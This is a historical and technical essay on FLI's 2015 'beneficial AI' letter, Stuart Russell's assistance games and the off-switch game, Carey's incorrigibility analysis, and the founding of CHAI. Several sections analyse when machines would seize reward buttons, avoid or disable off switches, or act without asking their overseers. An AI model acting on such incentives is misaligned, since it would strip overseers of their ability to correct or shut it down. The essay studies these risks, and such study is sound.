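Verification was the most mature of these subjects. Programmers had already checked an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, against a mathematical specification. A robot is harder to check because its designer knows only part of the environment it will work in. A machine that learns is harder still, since nobody knows exactly what it will learn. A machine that improves itself faces a further obstacle from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. A sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that another system of the same kind is reliable without becoming inconsistent.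 A machine that tries to prove its successor trustworthy before building it may run into this limit. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could get round it.

In its discussion of validity, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" explains why even a perfect proof would not be enough to show that a machine is beneficial. A proof about a machine has the form *φ* → *ψ*, meaning that if the environment satisfies the assumptions *φ*, then the machine's behaviour satisfies the requirements *ψ*. The proof does not establish that *φ* is true in the real world or that behaviour satisfying *ψ* is beneficial, and one needs to know both to conclude that the machine is beneficial.

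They illustrated the second gap with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell's textbook. Its owner asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. Suppose it keeps emptying the same gram of dirt onto the floor and collecting it again, until it has collected it a thousand times. It has then cleaned up a thousand grams, but the floor is no cleaner than after the first pass. This meets the requirement *ψ* extremely well, because *ψ* was mistakenly written in terms of dirt collected instead of the cleanliness of the floor.

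Nobody can close this gap with another proof, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare *ψ* with. Russell and his co-authors conceded this, so they knew that the word in their title was informal and that existing methods could not achieve the aim of "guaranteed" benefits. The paper used a good deal of mathematics and engineering, but left "beneficial", the word Muehlhauser had found unmathematical, as vague as before.

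The long-term part begins with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It argues that experts who call human-level AI impossible might be equally wrong, and that a modest investment in research is justified if the chance of achieving human-level AI is not negligible, just as people insure their houses without expecting them to burn down. Sceptics had to accept much less to agree with this argument than with *Superintelligence*. Etzioni and others who thought human-level AI was far off could accept it without changing their minds about that.

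The long-term part of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" covered most of MIRI's subject matter. It discussed machines that acquire resources, manipulate their own rewards or avoid being switched off because a machine that is off cannot finish its task. It used MIRI's term "corrigible" for a system that does not resist correction, cited six of the institute's technical reports and suggested that others might "extend or critique" its approach. The paper used the same headings for cars and for superintelligence, which presented this work as a later stage of ordinary software engineering. An engineer who had worried about validity in a vacuum cleaner could find the same problem in the long-term part, with higher stakes.

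### Where "Friendly" went

The word "Friendly" appears in the paper only once, in the references, in the title of Tegmark's own *Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge*, written for a workshop at the AAAI's 2015 conference. Tegmark, FLI's president, was thus still using the old name for one academic audience in the year when his institute used "beneficial" for a larger one, so he probably did not find "Friendly" embarrassing in every setting. It seems more likely that he or his co-authors chose different words for different readers, though neither the letter nor the paper gives a reason.

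The paper uses "beneficial" mainly to state its purpose and describes technical problems in words that engineers already knew. "Beneficial" occurs nine times, including in the title. "Safety" occurs about a dozen times, often in the engineering term "safety-critical" and once in "social safety net". "Control" occurs about two dozen times, counting headings and several references to control theory, an established branch of engineering. The phrase "AI safety" does not occur.

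In their conclusion, they wrote that people had called their agenda "anti-AI" and that they "vigorously contest this characterization". Russell had anticipated a similar objection in his slides, "You're just Luddites!!" He answered that the goal was to let AI research continue by making its results beneficial, and that this work should be as ordinary a part of AI as containment is of nuclear fusion research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) called alarmist coverage "hardly useful" and complained that most media reduced the issue to something like the *Terminator* films. These statements support the view that FLI and Russell wanted a name that sounded favourable to AI. But "Friendly AI" sounds favourable too, so that preference can't explain why the name was replaced.

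### Who wrote the letter

Accounts differ on who wrote the letter. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's 2015 interview with Russell, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, credits him with drafting the letter and signing it first. The news site Gizmodo credited the institute in *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*. FLI's list of frequently asked questions describes the letter as an initiative of the institute, "especially the FLI founders" and Russell, in collaboration with AI researchers.

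This is the best answer available, because it includes both claims and FLI was in a position to know. Russell was also a member of FLI's advisory board, so crediting him does not rule out crediting the institute. The research paper has three authors and acknowledges a major contribution by János Kramár and Richard Mallah to its first version. Kramár worked for FLI, had been a visiting fellow at MIRI's forerunner in 2010, and had run two workshops for MIRI's network in 2014. The paper also thanks Muehlhauser, among others, for comments. MIRI was not represented on the conference committee, but it had some influence on the text. It is not known which of these people first proposed the phrase "robust and beneficial".

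### Signatures and money

The letter had just over 70 signatures when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January. It had nearly 7,000 by the time *AI Magazine* printed it that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). FLI later reported more than 8,000, and its online counter eventually reached 11,251.

The first names mattered more than the total number of signatories. *AI Magazine* printed the earliest signatories in what its editors described as the order of signing, starting with Russell, the president of the AAAI, Horvitz and Selman. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in deep learning, come soon afterwards. Musk is 37th, Bostrom 45th and Yudkowsky 48th. The names are grouped so neatly by profession and employer that somebody probably arranged them. A reader starting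 at the top would have passed dozens of AI researchers before reaching the people whose warnings had annoyed the field in 2014.

The list also includes people who had been on opposite sides. Etzioni signed, despite his complaints in 2014. Goertzel, who had once distanced himself from "Friendly AI", signed too. So did Muehlhauser, as well as Ord, who had asked for a new name. Each of them could support beneficial AI without changing his other views.

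On 15 January, Musk promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI "beneficial". In the announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he also observed that leading researchers were "saying that AI safety is important", although the letter they had signed does not contain the word "safety". He used the two names within a few lines as if they meant the same. Five days later, a Russian news agency's report, Energy Daily's *Musk donates $10M to keep Artificial Intelligence friendly* (2015), returned to the older word "friendly". FLI had little influence on the words other people used, as Gizmodo's "letter of warning" also shows.

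Most of the money was for technical research, according to CSER (2015), and the rest was for subjects such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Quanta Magazine reported that about 300 research groups had applied by the end of March. In July FLI chose 37 projects, about one in eight. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions a grant of $136,000 to study how people could keep meaningful control over AI weapons, and $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, added funds. The first round totalled about $7 million, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*.

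FLI advertised the program as research to keep AI beneficial, but its list of past work, *AI Activities*, shows that by October 2016 it was presenting the people it funded under the heading "AI Safety Research". By then its page about San Juan also had "AI safety conference" at the top. "Beneficial" had become FLI's public term for its aim, while the researchers it funded were becoming a field called AI safety.

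### Winning researchers over

In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, shortened the phrase in his title to "beneficial AI". He treated promoting it as a social problem because someone has to motivate developers to choose beneficial designs. He distinguished "extrinsic" measures, which are rules or rewards that influence researchers whether or not they care about the aim, from "intrinsic" measures, which make them want to pursue it.

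Baum considered the intrinsic kind at least as important, and paid particular attention to the social psychology of AI researchers. A rule works badly when the people subject to it resent it and know more about the technology than the people enforcing it. Alarm can produce that resentment. Researchers who hear that AI may destroy the world also hear that their careers are part of the danger, which gives them a strong reason to reject the argument. An appeal to do good with AI starts from most researchers' existing belief that their work does good.

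The San Juan meeting fits this theory well. FLI let prominent AI researchers plan the meeting and sign the letter first, and presented the problem as one that AI researchers could take pride in solving. But FLI also offered $10 million, which is an extrinsic measure by Baum's own definition. Some of the 300 groups may have applied because they cared about the aim and others because they needed grants, and nobody can tell from the number of applications how many had each motive. Baum also had a stake in the matter, since he disclosed that an FLI grant had paid for part of his work.

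The same agreeableness leaves "beneficial" open to the charge that it excludes nothing. Within two weeks of the letter's release, Anders Sandberg, an FHI researcher who had signed it, asked in *Artificial intelligence* (2015), "who in their right mind would not want AI to be beneficial?" He replied that AI researchers usually tried to make systems useful rather than beneficial. They made systems better at a task such as translation or driving and paid less attention to the consequences. A better translation program gives people cheaper translations, but it may also put translators out of work and spread mistakes that nobody checks. Sandberg thought the letter's priorities made sense even to someone who did not worry about superintelligence.

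Sandberg's answer shows that the letter had a point, which was to ask researchers to consider consequences they had been leaving to others. It does not fully answer the charge, because a signatory could agree with all of this without stopping or changing anything. The letter sets no limit on research into more capable AI, and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" presents its topics as examples. Someone who believed that faster progress was the best way to cure disease could sign the letter and continue the same work. FLI did make choices when it awarded grants, but its reviewers had to judge the proposals and could not have picked the 37 recipients using the word "beneficial" alone.

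This may have been a reasonable compromise for a first letter. FLI needed to show that concern about AI's effects was respectable, and some of the signatories who helped show this would probably not have signed a stricter text. But nobody could tell from the signatures how many researchers took the long-term danger seriously. Musk nevertheless cited them as support for AI safety, and others could cite them as support for work on self-driving cars.

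Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, tried to give the shared aim a clearer boundary. He described a dispute between "presentists", who wanted attention for existing AI, and "futurists", who wanted it for AI that might come later. He thought that they should make peace and recognize a different division, between people who build AI for its intellectual interest and people who build it to benefit society. This distinction excludes the first group from beneficial AI, but few researchers would put themselves in that group, and the letter had not required anyone to choose. FLI first set out a list of principles for beneficial AI at its 2017 conference at Asilomar.

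## Stuart Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

The 2015 letter left "beneficial" without a technical meaning. Russell, the letter's first signatory, spent the next two years trying to define the term with a small group at Berkeley. He wanted a theorem showing that, under stated assumptions, people are better off with a machine than without it.

### From "provably aligned" to "provably beneficial"

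Russell first wrote "provably aligned" rather than "provably beneficial". On 14 November 2014, in the exchange over Lanier's essay, he wrote that AI researchers should stop aiming at pure intelligence and build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He used the same words in his other essay for Edge. When Quanta Magazine asked him in 2015 what they meant, he called them "a deliberately provocative statement", because proof and human values seem incompatible. His explanation claimed rather less than the phrase suggests. He said that human values might always remain somewhat mysterious, but that to the extent that behaviour reveals them, one could hope to prove that a machine would grasp most of them. He said a machine that had the basics right could not do very much harm.

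Russell did not switch phrases on a particular date. "Provably beneficial" was already on his San Juan slides in January 2015, with an asterisk on each word. That June, *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) described his Cambridge lecture to FLI's readers as being about "keeping future AI beneficial" and value alignment, without "provably". The asterisks appear again in *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell's slides for a MIRI colloquium. On another of those slides, he promises "probably approximately aligned learning", a play on "probably approximately correct" learning, a branch of theory about programs that are very likely to be nearly right.

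Russell had dropped the asterisks by January 2017, when he gave a talk called *Provably Beneficial AI* at FLI's Asilomar conference. His essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* has almost the same title. He probably wrote it in late 2016, since it cites one of his group's papers as a submission to a 2017 conference.

Russell is not known to have explained the change, but the two adjectives differ in meaning. "Aligned" means that a machine's objective matches what people value, and proving this would first require saying what people value. A machine is "beneficial" if it leaves people better off. A machine that does not yet know what its owner wants is not aligned with her, but it may still benefit her if it asks before doing anything drastic.

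A slide in the 2017 talk gives the "desired theorem", that the human is "provably better off with the robot". Russell's plan was to define a formal problem, assume that the machine solves it arbitrarily well, prove the theorem, and then gradually make the problem more realistic. Because the proof assumes an arbitrarily good solver, the guarantee does not depend on the machine being weak. Yudkowsky had also wanted such a guarantee in 2001.

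### The three principles

Russell put three principles into print in June 2016, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, and repeated them at Asilomar as "three simple ideas". His 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, has a revised version, which he restated in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In substance they are:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
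2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The first principle leaves the machine with no purpose of its own, not even survival. The second is unusual because AI researchers had accepted since the 1980s that a machine may be unsure about the state of the world, but had nearly always assumed that it knew its objective exactly. For the third, Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts not only people's choices but also commands, requests, inaction, artifacts and even social structures as evidence of what people want.

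The magazine article and the 2017 slides say "values" where the book says "preferences". Russell's restatements of the principles do not explain the difference. It is probably because "values" can suggest that programmers should pick a good morality and install it, which is close to the opposite of his proposal, and because he has complained about that kind of misreading. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, reports that Russell thought one of his essays had made a straw man of alignment, and Gardels's subheading warns that "putting values" in machines is risky.

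"Preferences" is also a more exact term. In *If We Succeed*, Russell defines them as preferences "among lotteries over complete futures", meaning how a person would rank gambles over everything that might ever happen. They include her views on tea and coffee as well as on war. The definition doesn't judge whether what she wants is good, which made the principles easier to express in mathematics but harder to defend as ethics.

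### Learning a goal from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each step the program takes, and the program searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998, the program observes somebody's behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it.

Suppose a household robot considers two hypotheses about its owner equally likely. Under *θ*₁ coffee is worth 1 to her and tea 0, and under *θ*₂ the values are reversed. Researchers often assume that people choose better options more often, but not always, with the probability of an action *a* proportional to exp(*βQ*(*a*; *θ*)). Here *Q* is the value of the action to the person, and *β* measures how reliably she chooses well. If *β* = 1, a coffee lover makes coffee with probability *e*¹/(*e*¹ + 1), or about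 0.73, and a tea lover makes it with probability 0.27. After seeing her make one cup of coffee, the robot should raise its probability for *θ*₁ from 0.5 to 0.73, and after a second cup to 0.88.

Some actions are less informative, even when the person never makes a mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a machine can infer when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. For example, suppose an observer starts at even odds between a person preferring coffee and liking both drinks equally. Someone who likes both equally will make coffee half the time, so seeing one cup of coffee can only raise the probability that she prefers it to 1/(1 + ½), or two-thirds. Watching for more mornings would help, but if exactly the same actions are always best for two goals, the observer can never tell them apart by watching.

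Inverse reinforcement learning does not by itself produce a helpful machine. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, all at Berkeley, pointed out two flaws. First, a robot that simply adopted the reward function of an owner who likes coffee would want to drink coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the owner's reward. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is not teaching the robot very well. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. The standard theory doesn't allow for such teaching or questions, because it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching.

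### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore described the situation as a game in which two players want the same thing but only one knows what it is. They called this game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Russell later called it an assistance game.

At the start, a state of the world and a parameter *θ*, which fixes what the human wants, are drawn at random. The human observes *θ*, while the robot has only a prior, meaning the probability of each possible value. At each step *t*, both players see the current state *s*ₜ and choose their actions, *a*ᴴₜ for the human and *a*ᴿₜ for the robot. Both receive the same reward *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *a*ᴿₜ; *θ*) and see what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. Each player tries to maximise the expected value of Σ *γ*ᵗ*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *a*ᴿₜ; *θ*), where *γ* is a number up to 1, and values below 1 make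 later rewards count for less.

Russell explained that a person "knows" her own reward function in the way English speakers know the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut". They act on it reliably but can't write down the rule. So she can't simply program her reward function into the machine.

The Berkeley group illustrated teaching with an example in which a person wants paperclips and staples, and values each paperclip at *θ* and each staple at 1 − *θ*. She makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If *θ* is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, probably by a good margin, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she hardly cares and makes 50 of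 each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution she makes one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only when *θ* is exactly one half.

The paper proves three main theorems. One is that the two-player game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than cooperative games with hidden information usually are, because the machine needs to track only the state of the world and its own beliefs about *θ*. Another is that when the machine can learn nothing further, it should act on its average estimate of *θ*. The last is that in some games, a person should not demonstrate a task in the way that would be best if she were alone.

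In a simulated navigation task, the group compared ordinary expert demonstrations with teaching demonstrations for 500 randomly chosen reward functions, and the machine learned more from teaching on every measure. It did best when it assumed its teacher was somewhat unreliable. It learned nothing if it assumed the teacher behaved randomly, and if it assumed perfection, too many reward functions led to the same path to tell them apart.

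The game also changes what a reward signal is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine that earns reward when somebody presses a button has a reason to seize the button. At Asilomar, Russell argued that the button press should instead count as a human action that gives information about the true reward. A machine that seized the button would then lose that information and gain nothing.

### The off switch

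Russell's best-known example of a machine with a reason to disable its off switch is a robot that fetches coffee, since it cannot do so while switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an uncertain machine would leave the switch alone.

The machine is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person, and it does not know *U*. It can act at once, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the person can then either permit it, which yields *U*, or switch the machine off, which yields 0. A rational person permits the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth the average of the larger of *U* and 0. The machine's incentive to wait is

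Δ = *E*[max(*U*, 0)] − max(*E*[*U*], 0).

This can never be negative, because the person removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. Economists have a similar theorem, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 on average. Switching itself off yields 0. If it waits for a rational person to either allow the action or switch the machine off, it gets +10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, for an average of +7.

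Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. She permits a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*. Acting at once is worth 1, so the machine stops deferring when *e* exceeds 6/13, or about 46%, and a more confident machine stops at a much lower error rate.

| Machine's belief about the action | Act at once | Defer, *e* = 0 | Defer, *e* = 0.1 | Stops deferring above |
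|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −20 | +1 | +7 | +5.7 | *e* ≈ 46% |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −20 | +9.7 | +9.9 | +8.9 | *e* ≈ 2% |
| Certain of +10 | +10 | +10 | +9 | *e* = 0 |

A machine that is certain of +10 gains nothing by asking, and loses something if there is any chance of a wrong answer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an error rate that varies with the stakes instead of a constant one. In their model, people err mostly when little is at stake, and permit an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* now means a less reliable person. If *β* = 10, the person permits the good action in the example 73% of the time and stops the bad one 88% of the time, and deferring is worth about +4.4. They accepted that deferring can be wrong, and wrote that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red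 off switch.

The argument works only if the person's choice depends on *U*. If lightning cut the power at random, the machine would learn nothing by waiting for it, and would do at least as well by either acting or switching itself off, whichever was better. This is also why AI researchers could ignore uncertainty about objectives for so long. Without an off switch or some other way to learn more, a machine makes the same decision when it faces a 70% chance of +10 and a 30% chance of −20 as when it faces a certain +1.

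*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by researchers at the Australian National University, criticises some of the original assumptions as unrealistic, including the bell-shaped distribution for the machine's beliefs and the formula for human mistakes. It treats the person as a rational player whose utility function varies at random, which allows it to calculate the machine's best action for any belief and any pattern of error. This makes the result more general, but the main lesson is still that deference depends on both the machine's doubt and the person's competence.

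### What the theorems establish

According to the off-switch theorem, deferring to a rational person is never worse for the machine than its alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. A corollary is that if the machine is certain of *U*, deferring is optimal only if the person is rational.

These results assume that the machine maximises its estimate of the person's utility and will do what it announced. They also assume that the person acts, at least approximately, on a utility function and can judge the proposed action. The game has only one person, one action and one working switch.

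In his essay, Russell made the stronger claim that in some cases the person's expected reward is higher with the machine available, whatever her actual reward function is. In the example, a rational person ends up with +10 if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, so her reward is never lower than it would have been without the machine, but it is no higher when the action is bad. If she can make mistakes, even this weaker guarantee fails in individual cases. With an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth +5.7 on average, but a person for whom the action is really worth −20 should expect to lose 2.

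His later wording is more careful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he wrote that a machine solving an assistance game has "non-negative value to humans", given certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. The support is the set of reward functions the machine considers possible. If the true one is not among them, no evidence can lead the machine to it. Russell credits the result about non-negative value to the paper that introduced the assistance game, but that paper's three main theorems are about computation, averaging and teaching, and none has the form of the "desired theorem" from his Asilomar slides. In the essay he claimed provably beneficial designs only "in simple cases", under assumptions that were "reasonable (if not strictly true)".

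This does give "beneficial" a definition. A machine is beneficial to a person if she gets at least as much expected reward with it as without it, measured by her own reward function. Nobody has to write that function down, which rules out the mistake made with the vacuum cleaner. But the programmer now has to specify how people's behaviour depends on what they want, and can get that wrong too.

### When the machine is wrong about people

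Yudkowsky, who had proposed in 2001 that a machine be uncertain of its goals, later argued that this uncertainty would not keep the machine correctable. He called this the problem of "fully updated deference". The machine defers because it expects to learn something from the person's decision. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it no longer has that reason to defer, and it will do what it thinks best even if they object. The table above shows the beginning of this process, with the machine's tolerance for human error falling from 46% to 2% as its confidence rises from 70% to 99%.

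A supporter of assistance games can reply that a machine which has correctly learned what people want does not need correction, and that a mistaken person may even be someone who would wish to be overruled, as with the toddler in the car. Russell also expects some doubt to remain, writing in Scientific American that the machine "may never achieve complete certainty". The supporter's reply works only if the machine's confidence is justified. If its prior was wrong, it can become confident in a false conclusion, and it will then treat an attempt to switch it off as a human error.

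Ryan Carey, whose research MIRI supported, made this worry precise in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In Carey's example, a machine must choose between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 90% of cases the machine has the correct formula. In the other 10%, a programmer's sign error gives it 2 + 52*θ*, so it believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky option whatever people tell it and however sure it is about *θ*.

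In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and *θ* is 1. Each of these cases results in a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the people in charge do. An off switch does not help if the machine can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty machine sees no bad outcome that a person might be trying to prevent.

Carey then made the machine obey the switch automatically. People could now order the safe option and follow it with a shutdown command, which would yield 1 if the machine worked and 0 if it did not, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty machine would avoid the place where the switch operated if it could take another route. Rewarding shutdown made even the sound machine shut down when it should have been working. Carey also tried giving the machine exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing,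 to make it indifferent to the switch. This worked when avoiding the switch had a small disadvantage but failed when it had a small benefit, for example because the machine could use the switch's parts for something else.

None of this contradicts the theorems, which assume that the machine has correct beliefs about *θ*, given the evidence. A machine with the wrong formula does not. Someone defending Russell's approach could make the machine uncertain about the formula as well, so that it gives some probability to a sign error and has a reason to defer to people. Carey answered that no one can compute with every possible world and every possible reward function, so programmers will have to use approximations, and the guarantee will depend on those approximations being free of serious bugs. Russell's colleagues had suggested that a machine begin by following orders and check whether its model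 predicts them well, but Carey pointed out that such a check catches only some kinds of error. In his view, an off switch is for emergencies in which everything else has failed, so it should depend on one small, verified component instead of a correct theory of human wishes.

### When the person knows too little

The original game assumes that the person knows whether the action is good for her. In a later, partially observable version, the machine and the person each have information the other lacks. Even a machine helping a perfectly rational person then sometimes does best by avoiding the off switch.

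Suppose a machine can install a software update. Only the machine observes whether there is a backup, and only the person observes whether the server is busy. Each has a 50% chance of being true. The update is worth +10, or −20 if there is no backup and the server is busy. If the machine always asks, the person will refuse whenever the server is busy, because she then expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, and the average result is +5. If the machine asks only when there is no backup, and otherwise installs the update, the average is +7.5. A machine whose only goal was to help her would therefore install the update without asking her half the time.

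In this example, the machine could tell her about the backup. That would solve the problem if she understood the message and had reason to trust it. Understanding and trusting it would be harder if the machine's decision rested on millions of observations, which is when people would most want an off switch to work.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Even a machine that learned people's preferences perfectly might not be good for them. A 2022 column in Quanta Magazine notes that people act against their own values, that their values change within a lifetime and between generations, and that it is unclear whose values a machine should learn.

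Russell raises most of these points himself. A chess player who makes a losing move did not want to lose, but a machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would infer that she did. Russell thinks machines will need much better models of how people think. Such models would improve the inference, but they could not come from behaviour alone. A losing move fits both a player who wants to win and plays badly and a player who wants to lose and plays well, so someone has to supply an assumption about human error before the machine can learn anything about what people want.

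Changing preferences are a more serious problem. In *If We Succeed*, Russell asked whether a machine in 2022 should serve the person as she was then, as she would be in 2035, or some average of the two. He also warned that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. His earlier essay had an answer for the simplest case. If the machine has to maximise the person's original reward function, it gains nothing by changing her, but it is also committed to preferences she has outgrown. A newborn has hardly any preferences about politics or music, and nobody thinks a machine should serve a newborn's preferences for the rest of the child's life.

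People may also want things that are bad for them, or want little because they have learned to expect little. Russell's example is a society whose members hand everything over to machines and slowly lose the ability to look after themselves, though they might prefer each step at the time. Machines could limit their help, he wrote, but people might choose to build ones that were "just a little more helpful".

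The definition of "beneficial" is incomplete when more than one person is affected. If an action is worth +10 to one neighbour and −8 to another, the theorem about a single person doesn't determine whether the machine should take it. Comparing the two numbers requires a common scale, which economists and philosophers have argued over for generations. Some people also want others to suffer. In the essay Russell suggested a version of Kant's test, which would exclude reward functions that give no positive weight to other people's well-being, since nobody would get much reward if everyone had such a function. The rule may be sensible, but it is a moral judgement that the programmer makes in advance, and the first principle was supposed to leave such judgements to the people the machine serves.

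### Playing larger games

For years, assistance games were too hard to solve except in toy cases. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made them easier to solve. The original method had to consider every rule a person might use to turn her wishes into actions, and the number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of possible wishes. Malik and colleagues removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. Their method also did not require her to be perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the simulated person taught the robot, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

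In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues introduced AssistanceZero, which builds on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by planning ahead and playing against itself. The Berkeley system adds a neural network that predicts what the person will do and what she wants. The researchers tested it in the video game Minecraft, where it helped people build structures without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals they had. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning, and human players needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help.

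This is good evidence that assistance games are no longer limited to paperclips and staples, but weaker evidence for the safety argument. A player who wants to build a particular house has a stable and fairly precise goal, can see what the assistant is doing, and loses little if the assistant misplaces a block. The objections about changing preferences, hidden information and faulty priors therefore have little force in that setting.

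*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shortens the game to a single exchange, in which the person picks an action partly to teach the machine and the machine takes that intention into account when interpreting it. The paper gives conditions under which this calculation, which takes less compute, recovers an optimal solution of the full game. It also uses its result about the limits of inference to explain why a machine that only watches can become incorrigible, since it may have to act on a guess that further watching would not correct.

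### What "provably" added

"Provably" implies assumptions, a theorem and a proof that can be checked for mistakes, while "friendly" describes how a machine treats people without suggesting how to verify it. Muehlhauser's complaint that "beneficial" sounded unmathematical is hard to make about "provably beneficial". The phrase is also close to "high-assurance AI", which Yudkowsky had been willing to accept. MIRI was looking for proofs too by 2014, but the name "Friendly AI" gave no hint of this. There is no evidence that Russell added "provably" for these reasons, but he evidently valued the word, since he kept it when he changed the adjective again. AI2050's *Community Perspective*, a profile of him as a 2022 research fellow, gives his aim as "provably safe general-purpose AI".

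People outside mathematics may wrongly take "provably" to mean that a real machine will certainly be safe. Russell was careful about this when he spoke to Quanta Magazine. He described how engineers prove that an air-traffic control program will prevent collisions by assuming a very cautious description of what aircraft can do, such as how fast they can accelerate. A proof that a machine is beneficial would need an equally cautious description of how people's behaviour relates to their wishes, and nobody has one.

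Near the end of his Asilomar talk, Russell asked whether AI researchers could change how they define their field. He observed that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" without adding that they don't fall down, because standing up is part of what people mean by a bridge. In his essay, he likewise wanted AI to become a field concerned with provably beneficial systems rather than with intelligence for any purpose.

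On this view "provably beneficial AI" is a temporary phrase, which researchers could shorten to "AI" once they had changed their standards. The capital letter in "Friendly AI" instead marked a special kind of machine with its own specialists, so ordinary AI researchers could leave the subject to them. Russell's comparison with civil engineering made the subject part of every AI researcher's job, though it also implied that his colleagues had been designing bridges without asking whether they would stand. Civil engineers can omit such qualifiers because they have tested materials, building codes and legal liability, whereas in January 2017 Russell had theorems about a few very small games.

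## "Human-compatible": the Berkeley center, the book and the textbook

In August 2016 the University of California, Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) for Russell and several colleagues, including two of his co-authors on assistance games. Russell kept "provably beneficial" for the technical goal, and CHAI still describes its aim as turning AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". But the centre's name includes neither "provably" nor "beneficial", and far more people see the name than read the mission statement.

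### A grant to build a field

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* gives Open Philanthropy's reasons, which were more about building a field than about any particular result. Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it. It also thought that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. Its staff had been studying how donors help new fields grow, and they had the impression that successful donors very often funded academic centres.

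Russell was another reason. Open Philanthropy knew of no "comparably senior, mainstream academic" who focused as much on the risks of advanced AI, and it considered him a good communicator whom the whole field respected. MIRI had worked on those risks for longer, but it had neither a university behind it nor a reputation like Russell's.

Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast so that it could check its judgement later. It gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider its reputation in the field reasonably good. The forecast does not mention research results such as a theorem or a safer machine. Two years is a short time to produce either, but the measures also fit a grant whose main purpose was to establish a centre for the subject.

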